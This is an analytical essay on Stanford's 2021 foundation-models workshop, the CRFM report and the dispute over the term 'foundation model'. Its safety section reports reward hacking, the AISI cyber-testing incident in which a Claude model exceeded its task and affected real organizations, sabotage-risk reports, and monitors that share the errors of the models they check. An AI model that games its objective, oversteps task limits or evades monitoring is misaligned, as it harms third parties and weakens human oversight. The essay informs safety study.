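# Percy Liang's Opening Talk at Stanford's 2021 Workshop on Foundation Models

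## What was the workshop, and how did Liang present foundation models?

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that developers train once on a broad range of data and adapt to many tasks. The term dates from August 2021, when a group at Stanford University introduced it in a 200-page report, launched a research center named after it and held a two-day online workshop. Percy Liang, the Stanford computer scientist who directed the new center, opened the workshop on 23 August with a 25-minute talk titled "Foundation Models".

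The name "foundation models" was newer than the technology. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) points out that deep neural networks and self-supervised learning had both existed for decades. But the models had grown larger, and people had found that a single one could do a wider range of things.

### One model, many tasks

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers to improve the network's outputs. For years, the usual method required examples that people had labelled by hand, such as photographs marked with the object they show, and the cost of labelling limited how much data anyone could use.

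Self-supervised learning gets around that limit by taking the answers from the data. BERT, a language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018, is the simplest case. The training program blanks out a word in a sentence, as in "I like ___ sprouts", and the network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The program then adjusts the parameters to make the original word slightly more probable. In symbols, training lowers the average of −log p(missing word | surrounding words) over the whole body of text. Nobody has to label the text, so it can run to billions of words. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, on a close variant of this task, predicting the next word from the words before it.

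A model that guesses missing words becomes useful to most people only after the second step, adaptation. Suppose a newspaper wants three tools: one to sort readers' letters into complaints and compliments, one to find the answer to a question in an archived article, and one to pick out the names of people and places. With BERT, its engineers can build all three from the same trained parameters by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on examples of each task. They use a few thousand letters that staff have already sorted for the first tool, questions with the answers marked in the text for the second, and sentences with the names marked for the third. Each run adds a small output layer, slightly adjusts the parameters and produces a separate model, but nearly all of what each model encodes about English comes from the shared original.

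With GPT-3, the engineers don't have to change the parameters. They write a prompt that describes the task, perhaps with a few worked examples, and put the new letter or article after it. They can use the same network for a different task by changing the prompt. This is called in-context learning. Bommasani and colleagues stress that nobody had specifically trained GPT-3 for it or expected it to appear. In 2021 they rated the results "passable" over a wide range of tasks, which was more than anyone had achieved with a text predictor before.

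### Why Liang started a center

Liang had been a sceptic. His earlier research was on semantic parsing, which translates sentences into formal logic, and on adversarial tests that expose how easily language models break. He told his colleague Chris Potts on the CS224U Podcast (2022) that BERT had impressed him mainly by raising benchmark scores, and said, "I would not have started a center based on BERT." GPT-3 impressed him more because OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, yet it could answer questions, summarize, translate, classify and reformat dates.

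The center grew out of a conversation with Chris Ré, another Stanford computer scientist, about why Stanford could not train its own GPT-3. Liang remembered it as an almost whimsical thought experiment. In an earlier *Podcast episode* from Stanford (2022), Rishi Bommasani, the doctoral student who later led the writing of the report with Liang, credited the idea to Ré and dated it to the winter of 2020–21. The group planned to reproduce GPT-2, OpenAI's previous and much smaller model, as a warm-up. This took six or seven months, and in April 2022 the group was still working on the largest version.

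The team's smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, trained without visible trouble. At the next size, 355 million, some runs crashed: the network's internal values grew out of control partway through and its performance collapsed. The team eventually worked out that the small model would also have crashed if it had trained for long enough. One important remedy was to carry out a single multiplication in "attention", the mechanism by which these networks relate words to one another, at full numerical precision while the rest of the network ran at half. Bommasani said that hardly any published paper acknowledged the instability. Other laboratories had encountered it and found their own fixes, but had not published them. GPT-3 is about 500 times the size of the model that crashed. A strong department that understood every published idea could not quickly reproduce a result about two years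 old, which is better evidence for the report's claims about closed research than most of what the report itself offers.

By then Liang had concluded that even an impressive replica would not be enough, and in the spring of 2021 he asked around Stanford to see who else was interested. An informal community formed that March, with people from law, medicine, economics and philosophy as well as computer science. Stanford HAI's *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021) reported that the community included more than 175 researchers from over ten departments when the center launched. HAI, the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, is the center's parent body.

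### Two days in August

The report went online on 16 August 2021 and the center launched on 18 August. The workshop followed on 23 and 24 August, so the new term had been public for about a week when Liang spoke. According to the programme (Stanford CRFM, 2021), Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who co-directed HAI, gave a five-minute welcome, and Liang spoke from 9:35 to 10:00 Pacific time. Four sessions followed over the two days, on opportunities and responsibility, technological foundations, industry and applications, and harms and society.

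Each session had a keynote by a speaker from outside Stanford, shorter talks by Stanford researchers and an hour-long panel. The keynote speakers were Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic; Yejin Choi of the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI; Slav Petrov of Google; and Margaret Mitchell of the startup Hugging Face, who spoke on inequity. The panelists included Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Joelle Pineau of Facebook and academics from Princeton, Cornell, Hong Kong and elsewhere. One of the academics, Jitendra Malik of Berkeley, was a sharp critic of the idea of foundation models. Siddharth Karamcheti and Laurel Orr, two of the people who had struggled with GPT-2, presented their work on open infrastructure for training language models.

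Rylan Schaeffer listened to the workshop and posted short notes, *Stanford's Workshop on Foundation Models* (2021). He singled out Stanford computer scientist Michael Bernstein's point that when a technology becomes easier to adopt, more people use it, including in ways nobody intended. He also recorded Petrov's argument that greater scale alone would not let people control a model's behaviour or learn the reasons for its decisions.

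Stanford CRFM's programme has no abstract for Liang's talk. His position that month is on record in the first chapter of the report, which credits him with its overall framing, and in his comments to reporters around the launch.

### Emergence and homogenization

The report defines a foundation model as any model that developers train on broad data, generally by self-supervision at scale, and can adapt to a wide range of downstream tasks. The workshop invitation gave nearly the same definition, with "raw data" in place of "broad data". Neither version sets a minimum size or mentions language, so a model of images or proteins can qualify. Neither specifies how many tasks make a wide range. Both define the category by how people can use a model, so its boundary is imprecise.

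Bommasani and colleagues then base their account on two terms. *Emergence* means that a system acquires its behaviour through training, without anyone explicitly building it in. *Homogenization* means that many applications converge on the same methods and eventually on the same models. They describe thirty years of AI as a steady increase in both.

Before machine learning took hold in the 1990s, programmers specified how to do a task. A learning algorithm could instead learn how from examples, and one generic algorithm could serve many applications. For harder inputs, experts still had to write code that turned raw pixels or sentences into features the algorithm could use. Deep learning, from about 2010, removed much of that work because features emerged from training on raw data, and the same network design served many purposes. With foundation models, from the end of 2018, whole functions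 such as in-context learning emerged, and applications shared the trained model itself.

The last step needed scale and transfer learning, the reuse of what a network has learned on one task for another. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* attributes the scale to more data, graphics processors whose speed and memory had grown tenfold in four years, and the Transformer, a 2017 network design that uses such hardware well. It places the turning point in research practice around BERT. Before 2019, self-supervised language modelling was one subarea of language research among several. Afterwards, nearly every leading system in the field was adapted from BERT or one of a few similar models.

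"Emergence" covers two claims here, which have not held up equally well. The first is that nobody designed the behaviour into the model, which is true of in-context learning. The second is that an ability can appear at some size without any sign of it in smaller models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues including Liang, bases its definition on the second claim. It calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody can predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

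Schaeffer, who took notes at the workshop, replied with two colleagues in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps are artefacts of scoring, because a test that credits only perfect answers can show a sudden leap where a finer measure shows steady improvement. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Du and colleagues (2024), then identified tasks on which models perform at chance until their prediction error in training falls below a threshold, even on continuous measures. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey by Berti and colleagues, still treated the question as open.

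Homogenization has drawn less dispute as a description. Google's search engine, which had about four billion users according to the report, already used BERT as one of its signals. Liang noted in Axios' *AI's shaky foundations* (2021) that Facebook's researchers had built a larger model on BERT and used it in content moderation. There he called the qualities that made such models attractive "a double-edged sword". Applications built on a shared model inherit its faults, and can all benefit when a team fixes one. The benefit is less immediate than the report suggests, because a fine-tuned copy keeps its old parameters until someone repeats the adaptation. In *Reflections on Foundation Models*, written that October, Bommasani and Liang (2021) used the same image and compared the shared models to societal infrastructure, which can also become a single point of failure.

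The two ideas are more worrying together than apart. If engineers had specified a model's behaviour, they could at least check the specification before thousands of products came to depend on it. With an emergent system, they build first and then, as Liang told Axios, "discover what it can do". He told VentureBeat by email, for *Foundation models risk exacerbating ML's ethical challenges*, that emergent capabilities make it hard to know a model's biases and failure modes, while commercial incentives favour deploying it anyway. This is the core of Liang's case, and it holds whether or not capabilities appear in sudden jumps, because a capability can improve smoothly and still be one that nobody thought to test for.

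### The foundation and the house

The word "foundation" was meant to convey all this to people outside the field. Liang explained the metaphor in Emerging Tech Brew's *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021). The models are incomplete ("it's just the foundation, it's not the entire house"), and they are critical infrastructure on which much else rests. The word does not imply that they are sound. "In fact, they are shaky foundations," he said. That is blunter than the report, which says only that its authors could not tell whether the foundation was trustworthy.

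The metaphor of a foundation as something unfinished fits BERT better than GPT-3. Hardly anyone would use BERT without fine-tuning it first, and Bommasani and colleagues say that people should not normally use any foundation model directly. But GPT-3 needed only a prompt, and if a sentence of instruction counts as finishing the model, being "unfinished" seems to be a matter of degree. The other part of the metaphor, that a foundation supports what is built on it, fits both models. Critics at the workshop doubted that people would hear "foundation" and think of something shaky.

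The incompleteness of foundation models also matters in practice. Bommasani and colleagues divided the life of a model into five stages: people create data, someone curates it into a dataset, developers train the model, others adapt it, and an organization deploys the result to the public. Different organizations may handle different stages. They therefore considered it too coarse to ask whether a foundation model is ethical, because an objection to how someone gathered the data calls for a different remedy from an objection to a product. A model that can produce toxic text might be tolerable if whoever adapts it adds adequate filters. They wanted warning labels on research models unfit for deployment, and much stricter testing for any model that affects people's lives. They conceded that this is difficult, because most researchers see only the training stage, when nobody knows all the ways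 a model will be used.

### The case for universities

In 2021, companies built almost all foundation models, with the non-profit Allen Institute for AI as a notable exception. Bommasani and colleagues argued that universities should have a much larger part in this work because they house lawyers, economists and ethicists alongside engineers, and these experts can shape a model's design from the start instead of auditing it afterwards. They also argued that universities have different incentives from companies, comparing the technology industry to drug companies, which have little reason to develop malaria treatments for patients who cannot pay.

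The obstacle was access. OpenAI had not released GPT-2's training data or GPT-3's parameters, and it let only a limited pool of people use GPT-3 through its servers. Google had released BERT, but most researchers could not afford to train a model like it. Studying small models would not be enough, the report argued, because in-context learning had appeared only in large ones, so "scale is needed to even ask the right questions". This part of the argument depends on the disputed kind of emergence. If abilities grow smoothly under the right measure, universities can learn more from small models than the report acknowledged. Liang later took a middle position, telling the CS224U Podcast that models of around 20 billion parameters would be enough for much of the research.

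The report suggested that government provide funding and computing power, citing the Hubble Space Telescope and the Large Hadron Collider as precedents and a proposed National Research Cloud as a first step in the United States. It said that pooling volunteers' computers, as Folding@home does to simulate proteins, might also be possible, though slow connections between the machines made this an unsolved technical problem.

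Stanford stood to gain from all of this, and the argument depends on university researchers being more detached from industry than they are. In 2022, Potts asked Liang how independent the center could be when companies fund Stanford's research and hire its students. Liang compared the center's position to that of computer-security researchers, who report a flaw privately, give the company time to fix it, and go public if it does not. He added that he wanted companies to disclose more because they know far more than the center about the harm their models cause.

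## What risks did the report set out, and how have they fared?

Bommasani and colleagues set out the harms of foundation models mainly in their fifth chapter, on society. Its six sections, each by a different team, cover inequity, misuse, the environment, law, economics and the ethics of scale. In the technology chapter, another team wrote a few pages on AI safety and alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue what people want.

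### Bias in the model and harm in use

The inequity section distinguishes intrinsic bias, which is a property of the model itself, from extrinsic harm, which people suffer when the model is used in a product. A model may stereotype a group, omit it or give too much weight to another group's outlook, but these biases stay latent until the model is deployed. People might then receive abuse from a chatbot, or have a job interview garbled by a speech recognizer that works poorly on African American English.

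The best-known example of intrinsic bias came from GPT-3. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (2021), Abubakar Abid, Maheen Farooqi and James Zou had the model complete "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the completions involved violence. Prompts about other religious groups produced far fewer violent completions. Adding strongly positive descriptions of Muslims before the prompt cut the figure to about 20%, still higher than for the other groups. Zou, a Stanford researcher, presented the result at the workshop. The result is now historical, since it describes a model from 2020. A company building a product on GPT-3 could reduce this bias with a better prompt, but only OpenAI could change the model itself.

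This division between companies makes blame hard to assign. In 2021 a person harmed by a product had no standard way to get a complaint to the developer of the underlying model, and Bommasani and colleagues knew of no widely adopted framework for deciding which company owed a remedy. They called technical fixes "severely limited" and cited evidence that some could worsen inequity.

Su Lin Blodgett and Michael Madaio thought the chapter on applications lacked this caution. In that chapter, Bommasani and colleagues hoped that models could use textbooks, formulas and video to generate exercises, give teachers feedback and adapt lessons to each pupil. They mentioned privacy, plagiarism and unequal access as concerns that would arise if the models succeeded. In *Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education* (2021), Blodgett and Madaio replied that the benefits were unlikely and that scale was itself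 a hazard. A single system used in many schools can spread one group's language and assumptions, and it favours the parts of teaching that data can capture. Their point about scale is stronger because it applies even if the models perform well.

### Misuse, energy and law

The argument about misuse is mostly about cost. A Russian influence operation aimed at Americans had a budget of $12.2 million in 2017, and a later campaign paid American freelancers $75 to $200 an article. Bommasani and colleagues reasoned that a propagandist with a generative model could replace the writers with a few editors and tailor one message to many audiences, or to a single person they wanted to harass. They expected the same models to become good at detecting such material, and warned of an arms race between the two uses. Reported AI incidents reached a record 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026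 AI Index Report* (2026). This only weakly supports the forecast, because the count includes accidents as well as misuse and depends on what people report.

For the environment, the report gives a formula for the overall value of a model M:

V(M) = S(M) − C(M) − E(M) − O(M)

S is the net social and environmental benefit in dollars, C the social cost of the carbon emitted, E the cost of the energy and O other environmental damage, such as pollution from chip factories. The report uses $105 per metric ton of carbon dioxide as an upper estimate of the carbon cost. On a grid that emits 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, that is about four cents per kilowatt-hour, while the electricity itself costs nearly fourteen. The carbon term therefore adds less than a third to the power bill, and a developer who expects any sizeable benefit will nearly always get a positive result. The formula was meant less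 to produce dollar values than to make people list the terms, and to get developers to ask who receives the benefit and who bears the damage.

The report advised training models where electricity is clean, such as in Québec, since training can happen anywhere. The computing that answers users' requests is often harder to relocate, because people are waiting for the reply. The report also estimated that BERT would have to be used for about 80 tasks before its training used less energy than building a separate model for each.

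The legal section, which deals with American law, is mainly a list of open questions. They include whether a company may scrape websites whose terms forbid it and whether training on copyrighted work counts as fair use. Others are who is liable when an adapted model injures someone or discriminates in lending, and who, if anyone, owns what a model writes. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge in California ruled that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

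### Jobs, ownership and disclosure

The economists on the team compared foundation models to the steam engine and electricity, technologies that raise productivity across a whole economy and prompt further inventions. About 13% of American occupations had a primary task related to writing, and together they paid more than $675 billion in wages. The team stressed that higher productivity doesn't necessarily raise wages, which tend to fall where a machine replaces workers and rise where it makes them more useful. In creative work, they expected the models mostly to make workers more useful, because the models still had significant limitations when used alone, though this reason is weaker for later models.

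Bommasani and colleagues also thought the gap between companies' private models and those open to the community would probably remain large. That forecast now looks wrong on capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best downloadable models about four months behind the best closed ones in September 2026. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but the research group Epoch AI arrived at a similar figure. The forecast was more accurate about openness. None of the sixteen notable open releases Mozilla examined came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

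The last section, on the ethics of scale, also discusses ownership. It warns that if larger models keep outperforming smaller ones, the organizations with the most money and data will control them and may write licences that send themselves still more data. The section calls for independent auditors to have access to models and training data, and for a neutral board to decide who gets to test a model before its full release. It also asks developers to consider not building some models. It rejects the usual defence that someone else would build the model and do it worse, arguing that people are responsible for what they themselves make. It concedes that when one company goes ahead, the others are under pressure to follow.

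Outside audits depend on disclosure, which CRFM has tried to measure. In October 2023 its researchers and colleagues at MIT and Princeton launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose the wages of the people who label their data. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reported scores from 12 to 54 for the first ten companies. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reported that their average was 37 and that the average for fourteen companies six months later was 58. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average fell to 40. Companies disclosed least about training data and computing power.

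Both changes partly reflect how the index was compiled. In 2024 the companies submitted their own reports, whereas the researchers had previously searched for public information. In 2025 the team raised the standard for several indicators and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Differences between companies within one year are easier to interpret. The leading companies scored around 75 in 2025 and the middle group around 35, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), so a company can disclose far more than most do and stay in business.

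### Ten employers and one model

The ethics team also discussed homogenization, the reuse of a few models across many applications. They feared that if one system misjudged a person, every other system would misjudge that person in the same way.

Suppose a qualified applicant applies to ten employers whose screening systems each wrongly reject 10% of qualified people. If the systems err independently, the chance that all ten reject this applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten employers use the same model, the chance is one in ten. These figures assume that every system has the same error rate, that the shared model gives the same verdict each time and that no human overrules it. Independence is the least realistic assumption, since human recruiters share prejudices too.

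In both cases, qualified applicants are wrongly rejected once on average. With independent systems, about 65% of them are rejected at least once, and almost none are rejected all ten times. With the shared model, 90% are never rejected and 10% are rejected by every employer. An auditor who visited only one employer could not tell the two cases apart, because the error rate there would be 10% in both.

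Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes, and even a little sharing makes it much more likely that all of them will reject the same applicant. If the ten systems share a single decision in one case out of five and decide independently in the rest, all ten will reject a qualified applicant about 2% of the time.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes. They used multiple-choice results from 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and from 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford evaluation project that Liang led. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both had answered wrongly and counted how often the wrong answers matched. On Helm, the answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among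 the wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% from random guessing.

Those baselines are too generous, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people taking an exam tend to choose the same ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. But they found that the more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even after allowing for whether they shared a company or a design. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this, since two good models would both be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer, but probably not all of it.

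They then had 20 models from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. In their simulation, every employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview from any of them. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the employers used the same model, the figure would be 75%, because they would all interview the same quarter. The 20% includes poor candidates who deserved no interview, so it doesn't measure how many people were treated unfairly. The simulation does show that buying from different suppliers removes much of the problem but leaves a good deal of it in place.

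In a second simulation, each employer had one vacancy and applicants could choose between offers. Sharing a model did not reduce the number of jobs, and the people who were hired got employers they liked better, because the favoured candidates had more offers to choose from. Among the markets that used language models, employers did worst when they all relied on one randomly chosen model. They did best with the latest model from each company, because the models' accuracy outweighed the harm from their similarity. Sharing a model mainly harms the people it underrates and the employers who would have wanted them.

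*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, found an even closer resemblance. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini predicted the outcomes of 568 questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. It was 0.78 after removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions. Some correlation is unavoidable because an unexpected event surprises nearly everyone.

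Bommasani and colleagues had expected shared errors to come from a shared model or similar training data. Both later studies found shared errors across models from rival companies, so the problem is broader than reliance on one supplier. Similar training data may well be the reason, but companies disclose too little about their data for outsiders to check.

### Goals, oversight and surprise

The pages on AI safety describe an extreme case of shared failure. If the same model ran in weapons, power grids and much of the economy, one weakness could disable several critical systems and their backups at once. Bommasani and colleagues thought the models of 2021 might be far from posing such risks, but presented the subject as worth studying early.

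The second possible cause of catastrophe the safety team described was a misspecified goal. Designers often have to reward something measurable in place of what they want, and a system may raise the measure without doing what they intended, which researchers call reward hacking. One program for landing aircraft earned a perfect score by applying huge forces that exploited a flaw in the simulator. The safety team argued that even a text predictor could pick up goal-directed behaviour from the people it imitated. A robot that learned from videos of humans might punch its operator if the videos included boxing. The team also expected developers to start training models to pursue goals directly.

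Developers did, and an incident in 2026 came close to what the team had described. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

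Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed this incident, and three others involving Claude models, partly on poor operational security. It also identified two alignment faults, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The second is almost exactly the 2021 worry, because the task was easy to specify and the model gave too little weight to what it left out. Nine in 43 is not a rate to expect in ordinary use, because customers only get the model with safeguards.

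The team's next concern was oversight, because people cannot easily supervise work they are unable to judge, such as a new chemical reaction proposed by a model. One response is to have models check other models, but shared errors are a problem here too. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, the marker overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it accepted mistakes it would have made too. They tested exam questions, not misconduct, but a monitor that resembles the system it checks could have the same blind spots.

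The team's most lasting argument was that nobody could say with confidence what a model was unable to do. A model has too many possible uses to list, new abilities appear as models grow, and a small change of wording can bring out an ability that earlier tests missed. GPT-3, for example, became much better at addition when people put commas in the numbers. Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, developed the point about growth in a commentary for the center, *On the Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021). He argued that if larger models keep showing new kinds of behaviour, people should prepare for failures that no existing system has shown, because extrapolating from present models will miss them.

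Anthropic later had to make a safety case under this uncertainty. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, rated the risk of misaligned actions that contribute to catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 called the risk low. It argued that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have escaped notice.

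METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that argument in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though the reviewers say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

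Limited capabilities are reassuring only until they grow, and Anthropic listed among its report's limitations that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

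## Why did Emily Bender and others object to the name, and what became of it?

Many of the people who disliked the name "foundation model" had already spent months arguing about the models themselves. They had in mind a paper by Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and co-authors including Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Gebru and Mitchell were leading Google's Ethical AI team when they worked on it, but neither was still at Google by the time of the Stanford workshop.

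### The parrot paper

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether ever larger language models were "inevitable or necessary" and described the risks of racing to build them.

Some of the harm was environmental. Bender and her coauthors cited an estimate that training one model, while a program searched for the best network design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. That procedure was unusually wasteful, and a single training run of BERT took only about as much energy as a flight across the United States. But their argument about fairness doesn't depend on the larger figure. People in the Maldives and Sudan were already exposed to floods and rising seas, and nobody was building similar models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

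They also thought the training data had grown too large for anyone to know what was in it. OpenAI had gathered GPT-2's text by following links posted on Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Another large dataset excluded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual, and so probably lost many pages that LGBTQ people had written for one another. Bender and colleagues proposed that developers set a budget for documenting their data and collect only as much as they could document within it, a rule that would probably have prevented GPT-3 if applied strictly.

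They also worried about wasted research. About a quarter of the papers they sampled from three leading language-processing conferences since 2018 cited BERT, and testing such models took time away from other approaches.

The "stochastic parrot" of the title is a system that strings words together according to probability, without reference to meaning. Whether that describes language models fairly is disputed, but Bender and colleagues warned that people would trust fluent text from such systems even though nobody was accountable for it. In one case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" in Arabic into "attack them" in Hebrew.

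Bender and colleagues wanted researchers to imagine how a project might fail before starting it, and to check whether a smaller system would do. They did not ask for a ban on large models. For uses where large models might help, like captioning speech for deaf people, they suggested looking for ways to limit the harm, such as watermarking generated text.

### Two departures from Google

In November 2020, Google managers told Gebru to retract the paper. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduced the message she then sent to colleagues. She wrote that she had told the company's public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. Her manager could read her the objections from a confidential document, but she was not supposed to know who had made them.

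Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave staff a different account in an email that Platformer also printed. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for reviewers. He also wrote that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru had set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone consulted, and Google accepted her resignation.

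Gebru announced on 2 December that Google had forced her out. She said she had asked to negotiate a last working day after her vacation, and Google cut off her email before she got back. Both sides agree that Google rejected the paper, but they disagree about whether her offer to leave later if Google refused her conditions counts as resigning.

Dean complained that the paper left out research, but MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reported that the draft had 128 references. It also reported that the draft mentioned efforts to shrink models and measure their bias, though the draft called these efforts insufficient. Missing research was also an unusual reason to block a paper that a conference was about to review anyway. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, said that the company had always checked his own papers for sensitive material,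 "never for the quality of the literature review".

Google dismissed Mitchell the following February. The company told Axios (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021) that she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data. A source told Axios that she had been searching company correspondence for evidence to support Gebru's claim of discrimination. Both women say that Google forced them out, according to TIME. The draft had six authors, but the paper published in March 2021 listed four, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether".

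### How Stanford chose the name

Bommasani and Liang explained the choice of name in October 2021, after two months of complaints. The group had first considered existing names, but "large language model" was too narrow because they also meant models of images, code, proteins and molecules. "Self-supervised model" described only the training objective, and "pretrained model" suggested that everything interesting happened after pretraining. They also felt that most of these terms didn't convey how carefully people ought to build such models.

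They then considered new names. Platform model, inframodel, base model and broadbase model suggested something to build on. Others suggested versatility, such as universal model, multi-purpose model, generalist model, polymodel, task-agnostic model and pluripotent model. The debate lasted several weeks and included a tournament between the names, in which everyone at the center had a say. "Foundation model" won, though Bommasani and Liang admitted that it was not everyone's favourite, even at the center.

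Besides the image of the unfinished house, they wanted the name to convey that a foundation needs deliberate building and inspection. They did not intend to replace the older terms. People could still write "large language model" to emphasize scale, or "pretrained model" when discussing adaptation. Bommasani gave a historical reason on the CS224U Podcast the next year, saying that deep learning became popular through computer vision and then spread to the rest of machine learning. He expected these models to spread from language in the same way.

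This is a good argument for a new term, because by 2021 researchers were already training models on protein sequences, and those aren't language models in the ordinary sense. It is a weaker argument for "foundation model" in particular, since "base model" or "multi-purpose model" would have covered protein models just as well.

### The charge of erasure

Meredith Whittaker, the faculty director of the AI Now Institute, thought the models already had a perfectly good name. She told Emerging Tech Brew that the new one was "an attempt at erasure", because anyone who searched for "foundation model" would not find the history that included Gebru's dismissal. Blodgett and Madaio also noted that the new name referred to models that already existed.

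Bommasani and Liang conceded part of this, writing that the new term carried a risk that earlier history and criticism would be "lessened or even erased". They thought this risk obliged people to bring up the earlier work when they used the new term, but did not justify calling everything a language model. They also argued that the name made the old criticisms more serious, because a fault matters more in something that others build on.

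The second argument is sound but limited. The first would be more persuasive if they had named Gebru or the *Stochastic Parrots* paper in their own post, which acknowledges the obligation.

Still, Whittaker's fear has mostly not come true. The older criticism was attached to the term "large language model", which remained in everyday use. "Stochastic parrot" also became famous enough for OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to joke in a 2022 tweet, "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender (2026) quotes the tweet in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*.

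### Whether to build them at all

At the time of the workshop, Bender questioned more than the name. According to Emerging Tech Brew, she wrote on Twitter, "Is 'Don't' a possible answer here?" and asked whether industry would listen if universities or governments gave that answer. The programme covered how companies, governments and universities could develop the models together, and who should be responsible for the harm. Critics thought that this took the models' wide use for granted.

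Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, saw the same assumption in the word "foundation". In a tweet quoted in *Has AI found a new Foundation?* (Marcus and Davis, 2021), he called the name a brilliant "PR stunt" that "presupposes them as inevitable to any future in AI". Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two long-standing critics of relying on deep learning alone, agreed that the new name was misleading. They asked why the Stanford team had chosen so grand a word if it did not understand the quality of the foundation.

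Bommasani and Liang replied that they had deliberately picked "foundation", which described the job a model does for the applications built on it, over "foundational", which would imply that the models supplied the basic principles of AI. To show the difference, they said that people speak of shaky foundations, but "shaky and foundational" sounds wrong. They neither claimed nor believed that the models alone were the foundation of AI.

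That addresses one reading of the name, though the distinction is subtle, and they acknowledged that many people found "foundational model" more natural to say. It doesn't address Riedl's complaint, because calling a foundation shaky usually implies that it should be repaired and built on.

On inevitability, Bommasani and Liang wrote that the current trajectory was not fixed. They called for data practices that respect people's rights, wider access and less concentration of power in large companies. These would all change how people build the models, so they only partly answer Bender's objection. The 2021 report had gone further by including a recommendation that developers consider not building some models, which makes "Don't" at least a possible answer in theory. Neither the report nor the October reply gave much reason to think that companies would follow this advice.

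Whittaker warned on Twitter that giving more researchers the computing power to build large models may strengthen "the few companies that gatekeep these resources". Stella Biderman, who led research at the open-source collective EleutherAI, told Emerging Tech Brew that industry control of research had once produced doctors who endorsed cigarettes. Stanford's proposal for public computing would avoid strengthening the technology companies only if the public did not rent the machines from them.

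Gebru objected to the pursuit of generality itself, so neither a different name nor better documentation would have satisfied her. In a talk reported in Stanford HAI's *Ethical AI Requires Institutional and Structural Change*, she said "there is a push for generality in machine learning" and that she was "totally against that". She wanted developers to work "context by context, community by community". A foundation model is almost the opposite by definition, because one organization trains it before anyone knows which communities will use it.

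### Money, attention and people

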